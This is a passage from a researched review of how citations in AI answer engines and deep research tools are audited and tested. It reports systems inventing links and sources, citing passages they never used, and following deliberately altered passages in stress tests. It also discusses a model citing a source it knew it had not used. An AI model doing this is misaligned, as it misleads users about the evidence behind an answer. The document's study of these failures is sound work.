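Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations per report. If 58% of those were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate citations. Yet only 2.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements per report had support from any source. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the software classed as irrelevant, which seems unlikely. Copilot's figures have the same problem. Gemini's citation accuracy also differs between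 the results table (50.3%) and the text (40.3%). The highest and lowest rankings may well be right, but quoting any single number as a product's error rate would be unwise.

The one-sidedness scores also need careful interpretation, because a list of reasons is a fair reply to a question such as "Why should we ban bottled water?" Stronger evidence of one-sidedness is that GPT-5 argued the opposite when asked why bottled water should not be banned, so two users could come away with opposite impressions of the same debate. The test is also easy to pass, since an answer with nine statements in favour and one against counts as balanced. The score ignores what the sources contain, so an answer could pass while omitting most of the contrary evidence in them.

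Deep research systems introduce a kind of error that is hard to spot in the finished report. Often one agent reads the sources and writes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through one of these systems, AI-Q. In one case, the note-taking agent had found pension statistics in several documents but cited only an OECD report that didn't contain them. The writing agent copied the figures and citation accurately, so comparing the finished report with the notes wouldn't reveal the error; a user would have to check the OECD report.

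### Audits of news answers

The BBC led the largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated nearly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context.

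According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers from four AI assistants had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did much the worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure doesn't describe any of the four well.

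"Sourcing problems" here include citations that fail to support a sentence, but a companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team also lists invented links, false statements about whether a source is available, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. An ALCE score would not reflect some of these. For example, an answer that credits a newspaper for an agency report can still be fully supported by the page it links to.

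Having journalists rate the answers avoids the errors of an automated judge, but broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation. The ratings may still be accurate, but ratings by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

The closest thing to a successor is a Polish replication that the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that the replication's results were close to those from other countries. The EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

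Smaller tests have found that many links fail before anyone can ask whether the source supports the claim. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) recounts a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts to trace quotations to their sources. That was soon after the product launched. In a later test, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the day's five most important news events in Québec, with the exact address of an article for each. As Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports, they gave him 839 links:

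- 311 led to an actual article.
- 239 were incomplete.
- 140 didn't work.
- The rest, about 18%, cited an invented source or a site that wasn't a news outlet.

Of the 311 articles, only 142 matched the chatbot's summary. Counting broken links, fewer than one link in five led to an article that matched. This was one person asking one demanding question, since a chatbot has to find fresh local news and judge its importance. But the result shows why an audit should report broken links separately. If it leaves out pages it can't open, as DeepTRACE did with roughly 15% of its addresses, the remaining citations may look better than the ones a user gets.

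### Newer audits in 2026

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited by AI systems, reports an audit by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 atomic claims. This looks far better than most of DeepTRACE's results. Some of the difference may be real progress, but some probably comes from the unit being counted. If a sentence makes four claims and one lacks support, the failure rate is 25% when counting atomic claims but 100% when counting whole sentences.

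A citation can also support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 real queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran an AI-text detector on the pages cited in the answers. The detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower, and a page written by AI can be accurate. But a model's error could be published on a website and then cited as evidence for the same error, with perfect citation recall and precision.

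### Language models as judges

DeepTRACE needed about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supports a statement, far too many for people to make. Most large audits therefore use an automated judge, and their reliability depends on how often it agrees with people.

ALCE's entailment model matched human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% of precision decisions (kappa 0.53). Its errors largely cancelled out in the averages. On one dataset, ChatGPT's recall was 74.7% according to human judges and 75.3% according to ALCE. An automated judge can therefore be accurate enough for comparing systems but too unreliable for checking an individual citation.

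ALCE's automatic check most often goes wrong on partial support. Its model answers only yes or no, so a passage that supports half of a sentence gets the same "no" as one about a different subject. If two citations together support a whole sentence and a third supports only half of it, ALCE labels the third irrelevant, though the human judges in the same study would have counted it. The judges agreed with only 66% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels.

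Changing how a measure is defined can affect scores even more than the judge's errors do. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers with ALCE's measures and with a revised version of them. Precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the revised one, while recall changed by less than three points. Readers can learn little from a precision figure without knowing which definition was used.

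Large language models are more flexible judges than small entailment models, but they aren't clearly more reliable. For 100 pairs of statements and sources, the correlation between DeepTRACE's judge and human annotators was 0.62. If the judge and the annotators each labeled about half the pairs "supported", they agreed on about 81% of them. If the judge was also equally likely to be wrong about supported and unsupported statements, a product with flawless citations would score only 81% for citation accuracy, and one with no correct citations would score 19%. On those assumptions, GPT-5's deep research, which scored 79.1%, would have nearly perfect citation accuracy. The assumptions may be wrong, but they show how much an error rate of this size could distort the results.

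The judge may also have favoured some products. According to the method section, most of the automated steps used GPT-5, and GPT-5's deep research mode scored best. A model might be more likely to mark claims as supported when the text is in its own style. The appendix lists GPT-4 as the judge instead, but the validation sample is too small to show whether either model was biased. Repeating part of the audit with another company's model as judge would be an inexpensive way to check.

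Citation scores are inflated when the model that scores a system's answers also chooses them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to the model ALCE uses as its judge. Recall for the chosen answers was 83.9% on ALCE's measure but 79.3% when people judged it. People had rated the ordinary answers at 74.7%, so the selection did improve the citations, but about half of the gain on ALCE's measure did not appear in the human ratings. Developers of systems that check their own citations should therefore test them with a different judge, preferably people.

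### Checking and repairing citations before display

The same tools can correct an answer before the user sees it. VeriCite, a method from Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, does this in three stages:

1. The language model reads all the retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations. An entailment model checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the system deletes any statement that fails.
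2. The language model considers each passage separately and, if the passage is useful, writes a short answer from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too. The system attaches the passage's number to each one that passes, so the language model doesn't have to remember where it came from.
3. The language model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and merging citations. Its instructions forbid it to change what the statements mean.

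In the *Titanic* answer, the first stage would delete the sentences about the budget and the box office. The second stage might restore them if it found a supporting passage.

Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of questions. VeriCite raised average citation F1 by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, compared with simply asking for citations. The averages were still only 50% to 59%, mostly because of low scores on questions that require several facts or long explanations. On the "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, VeriCite's answers were also less complete than those of the best alternatives.

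On one dataset, the entailment checks made answers easier to verify but not more accurate. Removing the checks lowered citation F1 from 77.7% to 68.9%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 41.6%.

VeriCite's citation gain is probably somewhat inflated, because VeriCite checks statements with the model from *TRUE*, which ALCE also uses to score citations. But the gain doesn't depend entirely on this overlap. In a smaller test on 200 questions, citation F1 was 80.0% with the usual checker and 79.2% when DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, did the checking instead. It was only 73.0% when the small model that wrote the answers also checked them.

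The final rewriting seems to introduce some citation errors. Every statement that enters the third stage has passed the entailment check, but only 81% of the sentences in the finished answers passed when ALCE scored them on the same dataset. Merging two statements can produce a sentence that neither passage supports, or attach a citation to the wrong half of the sentence. An obvious improvement would be to run the check again on the final text and show the separate statements wherever the merged sentence fails.

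VeriCite isn't designed to find disagreement, and its checker treats a passage that contradicts a claim the same as one that doesn't address it. But its second stage could reveal a disagreement by accident. Given the fan page, the model might write that *Titanic* won ten Oscars, and the statement would pass the check. The third stage would then receive two supported statements that can't both be true. Its instructions cover repetition, order and citations but not conflicts, so the model could report both figures or leave one out without saying so. Either answer could have perfect citation recall and precision, and only a score for contrary evidence would distinguish them.

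## Testing whether the cited sources produced the answer

An answer can pass every citation check described so far even if the model never used the sources it cites. A model may generate the claim that *Titanic* won 11 Oscars from its training data and then cite a page that happens to support it, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A faithful citation must therefore also be correct, so citing a page that the model read but misreported doesn't qualify. Citation audits usually test only whether the document supports the statement.

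When a system adds citations after finishing the answer, its search may return the page the model used, but nothing ensures that it will. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, which is slightly too strong. A model that cites as it writes may cite what it used, but that isn't guaranteed either. In some systems, the model chooses its evidence first and then writes from it. VeriCite's second stage, where the model sees one passage at a time, is similar. Even then, the model can fill gaps from memory.

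In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name the source sentences behind each sentence it writes and to label how it used them, as quotation, compression or inference. Readers can use the labels to decide how to check a citation, since an inference takes more thought to verify than a quotation. But the training rewards agreement with labels that GPT-4o proposed and experts checked, so a model that could answer without the source could still earn the full reward by naming the right sentence.

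### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. They used real search queries, with five Wikipedia passages for each:

1. The model answered the question and cited its sources.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens (words or pieces of words), and added it to the end of another document.
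3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the same phrase.

In one case, the model correctly said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage alongside its two original sources.

Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the second answer. In those cases, the model cited the planted document 12% of the time when the document came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited the document for something else.

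The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the name from its two original sources. The experiment does show that a few matching words are often enough for the model to cite a document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and found a much smaller effect. They planted four words from the answer in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim. On three sets of Wikipedia questions, the model then cited that passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On questions about other web pages, it did so for only 2.9% of claims.

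The test rules probably explain part of the difference. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the planted one to its list. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original. They also counted every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared.

Their main improvement was a control without planted words, which mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for having been cited. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control.

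Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. In twelve comparisons with the original model, the only clear difference was that one agent did worse on the web questions (5.9% against 2.9%). The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since the training never rewarded citing the right passage. The study could also have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points, and Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

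Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of these results. The planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites those words.

Many of the citations these tests catch are also plainly incorrect. In one, Qwen cites the plot summary of a Batman cartoon for the claim that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, an error that anyone who read the summary would notice. The tests reveal much less about the harder case, in which the cited page supports the claim but the model didn't use it.

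### Removing, altering and isolating passages

In three other tests, the tester saves the model's original answer, changes the passages used as evidence, and asks the same model the same question again. Suppose the model says that *Titanic* won 11 Oscars and cites Simple Wikipedia.

| Test | What the tester does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the Wikipedia passage | The passage made a difference | The model may have used its memory or another passage |
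| Alteration | Changes 11 to 12 in the passage | An answer of 12 almost certainly came from the passage | The model used something else, or rejected the odd figure |
| Reproduction | Supplies only the Wikipedia passage | The passage wasn't enough for this model | The passage was enough, or the model knew the answer anyway |

Redundant sources can mislead someone who uses the removal test. If two passages both give the answer 11, deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, and the tester may conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both avoids this mistake. If the model still answers 11, it can answer from memory, but it may still have used the passages when they were there.

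A changed answer can also mislead, because a model told to use only the passages may say it doesn't know once the passage is removed, even if the number came from its memory. Answers can also vary by chance. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models the same questions 50 times each with random sampling turned off. Between 97% and nearly 100% of the answers agreed in meaning, depending on the model and dataset. Chance therefore mattered little in their setting, but a tester who leaves random sampling on should first repeat the question without changing anything.

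Changing the figure in the source from 11 to 12 gives the best positive evidence that the model used the source, because a model is very unlikely to produce the false figure from memory. The tester has to change every copy of the figure, though, or the model may take 11 from another passage.

### ContextCite

Researchers had long deleted parts of a model's input to see which parts mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a practical way to attribute a generated answer to the text supplied with the question, and later work on citations started from it.

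ContextCite splits the supplied text into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, and measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the remaining text. After a few dozen rounds, it fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, which is zero for most sentences. The weight estimates how much the sentence raises the probability of the answer.

Deleting sentences at random reduces the problem of redundant sources. If each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, two sentences that both contain the figure 11 will be missing together in about a quarter of the rounds. The answer becomes less probable in those rounds, so both sentences get some credit. The weights are still approximate, because a sum of separate effects can't show that either sentence alone would have been enough. The method also requires the probability of a given text, which many commercial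 services don't provide.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train models, with a reward that combines the removal and reproduction tests. A citation gets a high reward if deleting the cited sentences makes the answer much less probable and keeping only those sentences leaves it about as probable as before. This training raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. Rewarding citations directly seems more promising than rewarding correct answers and hoping that the citations improve too.

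### Following an altered passage

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent alteration test. They first asked fifteen systems a set of questions without documents and noted which questions each system answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it backed a particular wrong answer, and asked the questions again with the documents.

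Each system got the question under two instructions, one strict and one soft. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The soft instruction allowed the system to use what it already knew when the documents conflicted with its knowledge. In one example, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, but the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. The model kept the correct answer under the soft instruction and switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

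The table shows how often systems gave the planted wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly without documents. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and the medical questions come from US licensing exams. The figures are averages for each group of systems.

| Systems | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
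| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

The instruction made a large difference for every group. GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to 20% of the trivia questions under the strict instruction and to 8% under the soft one. Whether an answer follows its sources therefore depends on the developer's prompt as well as the model, and users normally can't see that prompt.

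The comparison between groups is less reliable, because each system was tested only on the questions it had answered correctly without documents. The search agents' high figures may also come from their underlying models rather than their training.

People who checked 1,000 of the edits found that 88% met every criterion, including fluent wording and clear support for the wrong answer. The instruction made slightly more difference on the edits that passed, so badly written edits don't explain the effect. On average, systems gave the planted answer most often when it came near the end of the passage. Khan and Bhuyan always planted their words there, so their rates might have been lower if they had put the words elsewhere.

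When a system copies a wrong answer from an edited passage, it has relied on that passage, so a citation to it would accurately show where the answer came from, even though the answer is wrong. Telling a model to follow its documents may therefore make its citations more faithful but its answers worse. In a separate test, the strict instruction led two small models to abandon a larger share of their correct answers (increases of 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points). There was no clear evidence that it helped them correct their wrong answers.

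When a system kept its original answer, the test can't show whether the system used its memory or another document that still gave the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also scored only the answers, so they didn't measure whether a system that answered from memory would have cited the document anyway.

### Verifiable provenance

The later version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) adds a reproduction test. The researchers took the cases where Command R+ had cited a planted document and gave the model only the sources it had originally cited. It produced the same phrase in roughly 30% to 40% of cases, compared with 14% to 21% when it saw only the planted document. They had expected the first figure to be higher and the second to be near zero. The first may be low because the model's wording varies, and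 the second may be above zero because the model answered from memory or because the planted words acted as a hint.

In a method by Lin and colleagues, a set of sentences counts as "verifiable provenance" if the same model, given the same question and only those sentences, gives an answer equivalent to the one it gave from the full text. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

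Journalists searching police files for the names of officers who had used force often read whole documents to check the model's answers, and one file ran to 35 pages. Deleting sentences one at a time from a full document would find a minimal set that still produces the answer, but on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question.

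Their system, BLIP, does it in two phases:

1. It splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In the simplest version, it adds blocks in that order until the model gives the same answer again.
2. It deletes sentences from those blocks and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.

On three datasets, one version of BLIP cut the text to between 3% and 8% of its original length. Finding the remaining sentences cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as asking the original question.

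Asking a model for its sources worked much less well. Lin and colleagues gave models their own answers and asked which sentences had contributed to them. Those sentences were enough to reproduce the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. Failure to reproduce the answer doesn't prove that the named sentences played no part, because the model may have needed other sentences to understand them.

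BLIP's sets reproduce the answer 100% of the time, but only because BLIP rejects any set that doesn't. A set can reproduce the answer without supporting it. In one example, the question is when a scientific paper came out. The title page gives the year, but so does an entry in the reference list for a different paper. That entry is enough to reproduce the answer, although it is no evidence for it. BLIP can return several minimal sets so that a person can look for one that supports the answer.

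The method works badly for some questions. If someone asks for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, the number 3 alone may be enough to reproduce the answer, but it doesn't show how the model calculated it. A minimal set can also be meaningless when the model could answer without the sources. For the *Titanic* question, almost any sentence might "reproduce" the 11 Oscars, so the tester should first ask the question without any source text.

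Adding text can also change the answer. When Lin and colleagues started with a minimal set of sentences and added back others from the document, the model's answer changed about one time in ten. So a passage that is enough to produce the answer on its own may not have decided the answer when the model read it among many others.

### Whether a user needs a faithful citation

Someone who only wants a source for the number of Oscars may not care where the model got it. If the cited page is reliable and supports the claim, they can use it, even if the model found the page after producing the answer. Historians do much the same when they remember a date and then look up a reference for it, and this doesn't make the reference less reliable. Relying on documents can even be harmful. A model that ignores a document's error and answers correctly from memory is more useful than one that repeats the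 error and accurately cites the document as its source.

Faithfulness matters more when the user will ask more questions. Suppose a model gives the correct number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and cites a government page. If it took the number from the page, its answer will probably change when the page does, but if the number came from its training, it may keep giving the old one. The alteration test can often reveal which happened, while checking today's citation can't.

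Faithfulness also matters when readers judge an answer by its source's reputation. A citation to a medical journal suggests that the journal's evidence produced the advice. If the model generated the advice first and then searched for a page that supported it, it may have passed over pages that didn't. The cited article could support the advice and still give a misleading picture of the evidence. Wallat and colleagues argue that users need to know which documents the model actually used, but note that researchers still have to measure how misleading citations affect trust.

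A correct citation seems good enough when the reader intends to check a single claim. Faithfulness matters more when she can't check everything, as with a summary of 40 studies, or when an organisation is deciding whether to rely on a system for future questions.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that systems could list "model memory" as a source when an answer doesn't come from the documents. An interface could still link to a page that agrees with the answer, as long as it labeled the page as found after the answer was written. But the model may not be able to detect whether it used its memory or the documents.

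### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 editions, models should be accurate and reliable, cite sources where appropriate, and distinguish well-supported claims from weaker ones. On contested questions, they should present each view in its strongest form and give it space in proportion to its acceptance and support, which would avoid false balance.

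Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be open about its confidence and reasoning. It rules out deliberately creating false impressions, even with technically true statements. Claude could break that rule by giving a correct citation to a source it knew it hadn't used. If it couldn't tell where its answer came from, it wouldn't be deceiving anyone deliberately. The constitution also asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and warns against false balance. When Claude helps a journalist, it should source and check facts as a very good journalist would.

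The models' measured behaviour doesn't always match these aims. For example, DeepTRACE rated more than half of GPT-5's answers to debate questions as one-sided, though its test was imperfect. There is less evidence on whether either company's citations are faithful. Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could name sufficient sources, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 would follow altered documents. Neither study tested whether the citations in those models' ordinary answers point to the passages the models used.

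## What a user can check, and what the check costs

The removal and alteration tests require someone to run the model again on changed text, which most users can't do. A user can still check a good deal by following the links on the screen. The checks below go from the least effort to the most:

1. The source exists and its link opens.
2. The quoted words are in the source.
3. The passage supports the claim, with the same scope and date.
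4. The sources are independent of one another.
5. A search worded against the claim finds nothing stronger.

In a made-up example, a woman who has recovered from an illness asks an answer engine which medicine might prevent a relapse. It replies "Drug X halves relapse" and cites two sources. The first is a journal article about a trial, whose preview quotes "a 50% reduction". The second is a news story.

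### Checking the Drug X citations

Both links open, but many don't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of the web addresses in models' citations didn't open. Between 3% and 13% were invented, and deep research agents invented the most. Some dead links are to real pages that have moved or closed, so it is worth searching for the title if a link fails. When models could call a link-checking tool and correct themselves, dead links fell to under 1%, although the result depended on how well each model used the tool. Developers therefore have little excuse for leaving users to check whether links open.

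Some AI answers have no link to open. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) collected 3,481 answers to medical questions from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Of these answers, 327 cited no source. Citations were missing more often for long, complex or risky questions, where readers most need them.

For the second check, the woman opens the journal article in her browser, searches for "a 50% reduction", and finds the words. This takes a few seconds when the interface quotes the passage, and much longer when it links to a 20-page PDF without indicating where to look.

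Both Drug X citations would pass many automatic reference checkers. According to *SemanticCite* (2025), existing tools look references up in databases such as PubMed and catch wrong details or papers that don't exist, but they can't determine whether a paper supports the claim.

The claim fails the third check. The full sentence in the article describes "a 50% reduction in mean symptom score after 12 weeks". A symptom score measures how ill someone is now, whereas a relapse is the return of an illness after recovery. Everyone in the trial was ill when it began, and the researchers stopped following them at week 12, so the trial has no data on relapse. The article doesn't address the claim, but a hurried reader could easily miss this because "halves" matches "50%".

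For the fourth check, she reads the news story. It contains the sentence "Drug X halves relapse", so an entailment scorer would mark the claim as supported. But the story is based only on the same trial, which the reporter misread. She can tell it is the same trial from the number of patients, the hospital and the link to the journal article. The two citations therefore amount to one piece of evidence, which is about something other than the claim.

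An interface could make this check easier by labelling second-hand evidence, as the one built by Kambhamettu and colleagues does.

For the last check, she searches for "Drug X relapse no difference from placebo". This brings up a trial that followed 600 recovered patients for a year, in which 31% of those on Drug X relapsed, compared with 30% on placebo. This trial is much stronger evidence than the first because it measured relapse in people like her.

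Using a different search tool helps with this check. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites research by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The wording matters too, because a search for "Drug X prevents relapse" may return mostly pages that agree. Finding no contradicting evidence is only weak evidence for the claim, because researchers may never have published a disappointing trial.

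A fair summary would be that Drug X halved symptom scores in one short trial but showed no effect on relapse in a longer one. The woman can stop after the third check if she only wants to know whether the citations support the sentence, but she needs the fifth if she is deciding whether to take the drug.

The first two checks catch fabricated sources and quotations, which software can often catch too. The other three require judgement. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that scientific claims are substantially harder for both people and AI systems to check when the evidence has to be found in an open collection or only partly matches the claim's scope. The Drug X claim has both problems.

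### What the screen doesn't show

After all five checks, the woman still doesn't know whether the answer engine found the year-long trial and left it out. She also can't tell why it ranked the 12-week trial so highly, or whether either source shaped the answer.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares search logs with citations for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had 10 pages in its log and cited 5, though the paper's summary puts the citations at three or four. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of their answers. The logs for OpenAI's GPT-4o matched its citations almost perfectly, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs, partly because 7% of GPT-4o's citations weren't in them.

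These models are old, and the answers came through the companies' developer interfaces, so the apps may have shown more links. Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned with publishers who get no credit. The counts do little to help a reader judge whether an answer left out counterevidence, because they don't show whether the uncited pages disagreed with the cited ones. Five uncited pages might simply repeat the five cited ones.

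The table sets out what would make each hidden step checkable.

| Hidden from the user | Disclosure that would help | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved but not shown | A full list of the pages, with the text the model received | OpenAI's developer tool can return every address consulted; deep research modes show some of the sites they visit |
| Why passages were ranked as they were | The search queries, each passage's relevance score, and any later re-ranking | Gemini's Deep Research shows search terms |
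| Whether a source shaped the answer | The answer the model gives without that source, and the answer it gives from that source alone | Research tools such as ContextCite and BLIP |

Deep research modes disclose the most to ordinary users. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains how to choose which sources the system searches, and Google advertises that the system displays its "thoughts" as it gathers information. Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro*, a consultant's review of an older version, describes a display of search terms and websites. These displays don't show why one passage ranked above another, and a model's running commentary can omit or misdescribe what affected the result.

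In *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the Sources panel in ChatGPT's deep research listed unrelated websites during a task that should have used only one Google Drive folder. A single complaint is weak evidence of a fault, but without the panel the user would have had no reason to suspect one.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide a standard record of every search step, including relevance scores, and point out that existing logging software can produce one. Such a record would be very useful to auditors, but a patient is unlikely to read it or learn much from a relevance score of 0.83. A link marked "also found: a trial that disagrees" would help her more.

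The method in the third row of the table is the hardest to turn into a product feature because each test requires paying to run the model again. Relevance scores and removal tests both still seem to be tools for developers and researchers.

### How often people open the sources

Most people don't make the first check, which is to open a cited source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

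The 1% figure is probably a little low. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three cited sources, and they collected the search pages in April, by which time some of the sources may have changed. But even if the true figure were three times as high, nearly everyone would still read the summary without opening its sources. On a phone, the page may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

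The differences in clicks and ended sessions remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But the study was observational, so it can't rule out that AI Overviews appear more often for questions that need only a short answer.

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind external links, and people clicked them between 10% and 28% of the time.

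Part of the difference comes from the task. Warren's participants were paid to decide whether to use an AI verdict, and had up to five minutes for each claim. Someone who types a question into Google usually wants the answer and stops once she has it. Higher stakes alone don't seem to be enough to make people check. In one of the earlier experiments, people clicked only about 7% of the time even though the questions were about health.

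Participants could also get to the documents more easily, because they could read them without leaving the page. Warren and colleagues found that 83% of participants who got no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. This is evidence against their suggestion that explanations which referred to the evidence may have encouraged people to look at it. An explanation seems to have made some people feel they had read enough.

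No study here varies the task and the ease of access separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. An answer engine can change only the ease of access, for example by putting the passage next to the claim. That can't make someone looking up a film's release date care about the source.

### Source displays and the habit of skimming

Easy access to a preview may even reduce reading. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. They used an AI assistant built on Perplexity's Sonar Pro and had to cite at least four sources. Each person had one of four displays:

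- a list of sources that stayed hidden until the user clicked a button
- a card that appeared when the user pointed at a citation
- a list of cards at the end of each reply
- a sidebar with cards lined up beside the citations

People mostly skimmed. They often pointed at citations and cards, but every group averaged less than one click through to a source per reply. The group with pop-up cards opened sources 1.2 times per session and spent 23 seconds reading them, while the group with the hidden list opened sources 4.5 times and spent 69 seconds. Both groups put about 5.4 citations in their essays, so the pop-up group must have cited most of its sources without opening them.

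Easy access may have had such different effects in the two experiments because Warren and colleagues made whole documents easy to open, whereas a pop-up card makes it easy to read only a title and a snippet. In the Drug X example, the snippet is "a 50% reduction", which is the most misleading part of the article.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the hidden list when the assistant gave few citations, and higher when it gave many. Their estimates put the switch at roughly 18 citations per session, and the average session had about 26. A permanent sidebar may help people keep track of many sources. But He and Liu didn't control how many citations each person saw, so people who saw more may have differed in other ways, such as asking more questions. They found no clear effect of the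 display on trust or on how transparent the assistant seemed.

### Citations and trust

People trust a cited answer more even when the citations are irrelevant. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, presented by Ding, Facciani and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2025, describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations. Some groups got links from a Google search for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

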